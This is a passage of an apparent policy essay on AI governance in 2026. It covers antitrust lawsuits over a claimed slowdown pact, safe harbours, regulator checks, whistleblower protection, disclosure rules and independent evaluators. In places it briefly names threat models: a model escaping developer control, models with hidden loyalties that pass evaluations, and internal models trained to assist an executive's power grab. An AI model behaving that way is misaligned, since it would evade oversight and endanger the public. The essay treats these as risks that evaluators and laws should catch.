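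The first lawsuit came on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Musk's SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They say the companies made an illegal deal, largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with the essay. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they have proposed a nationwide class action on behalf of other subscribers. The companies had not commented as of 19 September.

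The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI could "kill us all" if powerful companies controlled its safety through self-serving private agreements. In their complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs argue that the law doesn't let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Much as Frosst does, they object to private companies making that decision, but they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

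They will have to prove that the companies made an agreement and didn't merely express similar opinions on the same day. They can quote Altman, who wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin its safety work. But nobody had announced a schedule, and a vague promise to slow down is hard to challenge in court. Such a promise also does little for safety, because rivals can't check whether anyone has kept it.

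Amodei suggested that the government issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes several ways to create a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which cooperation is legal. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives some protection to competitors who do research together, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could allow such agreements when they respond to a specific danger, for a limited time and subject to review. It could also copy the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

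The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could act without Congress by replacing the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. A group of companies could also ask the Justice Department for its opinion on a particular plan. Guidelines and opinions are quicker than legislation but give less protection, since state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

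Antitrust law is one of the few existing checks on the companies' power, so a broad exemption would do more harm than good. Companies can warn each other about a dangerous flaw without discussing prices or release dates, so a safe harbour could allow the warnings and still forbid those discussions. Felstead also warns against conditions loose enough to cover ordinary collusion. He thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at certain thresholds. Companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with each other, and elected politicians would make the decision. However, the government would then hold the power that the plaintiffs worried about companies holding.

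### Who decides, and who can overrule them

People can judge how much power such a rule creates by asking whom it covers, who decides, who checks the deciders, and how their power ends.

The White House accord covers only the companies that signed it, and any of them can leave. OpenAI wants every frontier developer to follow the same standards, arguing in a passage quoted by Mint that careful companies would otherwise be at a competitive disadvantage. Its memo *People must remain in control of the future* adds that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. A standard that binds only the leading developers can protect careful companies and preserve competition, but the memo doesn't define which companies count as frontier developers.

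Anthropic's October draft and Amodei's November outline differ greatly on who decides. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a release only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause at least $1 billion of damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) adds that no other department or agency could have suspended a model. These limits would have strongly protected against officials abusing their power. They would also have protected Anthropic from another order like the one that shut down its best models in June.

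In November, Amodei preferred to let an agency set capability thresholds and block any model that exceeded them without adequate safeguards, whether or not it posed an imminent danger. This is better suited to preventing catastrophe, because proof of imminent danger may come too late. But it gives officials much more discretion, and the agency can choose thresholds that stop a company the president dislikes.

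The November outline calls for a defined administrative process, but Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the start-up Argil, still thinks the regulator is the plan's weak point. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. A better law could combine the two proposals. The agency would set thresholds in public before anyone had trained the models they applied to. It could block a model briefly on its own, but would need a judge's approval to continue. This would make it harder to target one company with a threshold, and the government could still act within a day.

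Amodei also wants the federal law to set a minimum, so that states could pass stricter rules in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz quotes both passages and agrees with them. With these provisions, a state legislature or a jury could still act if the federal agency were captured. But the provisions wouldn't help a company that the agency had blocked unfairly, because a state could add to the federal rules but couldn't override them.

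The proposals are least detailed about how the power would end. None of Amodei's five principles sets an expiry date. Each waiting period ends automatically, though the agency could extend it substantially. OpenAI would let limits loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but somebody would have to decide when they had improved enough, and that person might want to keep the power to refuse.

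An expiry date would force Congress to decide again whether to keep a rule, but it wouldn't guarantee that the rule ended. Congress set many of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent. An expiry date could also remove a good rule just when models had become most dangerous, and it would give lobbyists a regular opportunity to weaken the rule. It would be safer to put an expiry date only on the agency's power to block models, and let developers' duties to test models and report incidents continue.

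Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would avoid some of this discretion. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports their view that slowing down isn't enough. A ban that applied to everyone would give officials fewer chances to favour one company over another, and no company would own a superintelligence. But someone would still have to decide which models counted as superintelligent, and a permanent ban would be hard to lift if people later found a safe way to build one.

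### Restraining the developers directly

A law that slows development doesn't by itself stop a company's leaders from misusing the models they already have. Other measures apply to these companies' leaders and staff, and lawmakers could adopt them even if they never agreed on how fast development should go.

Protecting whistleblowers helps against both dangers, because insiders are often the first to know that a model is misbehaving or that an executive plans to misuse it. Suppose 50 employees know such a secret and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is about 64%. If legal protection raises each employee's chance to 5%, the overall chance rises to 92%. But if AI has replaced most of the staff and only five people know, the overall chance is 23% even with the protection. This safeguard therefore weakens as companies need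 fewer employees, just as the public loses a protection when rulers need fewer soldiers.

VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. A legal channel to a regulator would let such employees give details they can't give a journalist without risking a lawsuit. The regulator would need staff who can judge the claims. The law should also cover contractors and former employees, and let everyone it covers go to Congress or a court in case the regulator answers to the person they want to report.

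Disclosure laws make companies publish information, but companies can still leave out the most damaging parts. Brittney Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) quotes Amodei's admission that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Mowshowitz worries that a developer could easily satisfy a reporting law without revealing much. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a separate policy of its own.

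Requiring companies to report specific facts would leave them less choice about what to disclose. For example, a law could make them state when they first used a new model internally, how many people have unrestricted access to it, and who can change what it has learned to refuse. The answers would help an inspector looking for a secret plan as much as one looking for an unsafe model. Some would also help spies, so companies might have to report those to a regulator instead of publishing them.

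Outside evaluators can check whether the published account is true, and Amodei's plan relies heavily on them. Karpf asks who would pay their salaries. Bank supervisors can demand answers because the government sends them, but a company can withdraw its invitation to an evaluator. Anthropic advertises jobs at around $400,000 even for beginners, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that may soon want to work there. If the company pays the evaluator a competitive salary, the evaluator may come to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the fraudulent energy company Enron. Anthropic's October draft allowed such payments as long as the evaluators stayed independent, which is hard to verify.

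After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect accounting firms and financed it with a compulsory fee on public companies. AI developers could pay a similar fee in proportion to their computing power, and a public body could use the money to hire evaluators and assign them to developers. Evaluators could also agree to wait a set period, such as two years, before working for a company they had inspected. They would need better access than they have now. Mowshowitz says developers haven't fully provided the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

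Amodei would have the evaluators check safety practices, report incidents and assess how a company trains its models for alignment. A model that would obey the company's chief executive in a power grab might pass these checks. The law should therefore require evaluators to look for hidden loyalties too, and let them report to someone outside the company without its permission.

Developers can also write limits into the principles they train a model to follow. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, prohibits the model from ever helping anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Because the text is public, anyone can test whether Claude follows it, and employees can object if executives ask them to remove a clause.

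Sacks, by contrast, said in a post that Freedom Bunker reproduces that he worries most about a company training a superintelligence to see itself as a being free to reject human instructions, including its creator's. He called this "a recipe for Frankenstein". His worry is reasonable if the model may refuse any instruction, but much less so if it may refuse only to help with a coup and must still accept correction and shutdown.

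The constitution also applies mainly to the models Anthropic offers for general use, and Anthropic says some specialised models don't fully fit it. Someone inside a company who planned to seize power would probably use a model that outsiders had never seen. Evaluators would have to test internal models too, including those trained for the military or for the company's own research, and check that nobody had trained them to stop refusing to help with such a plan since the last inspection.
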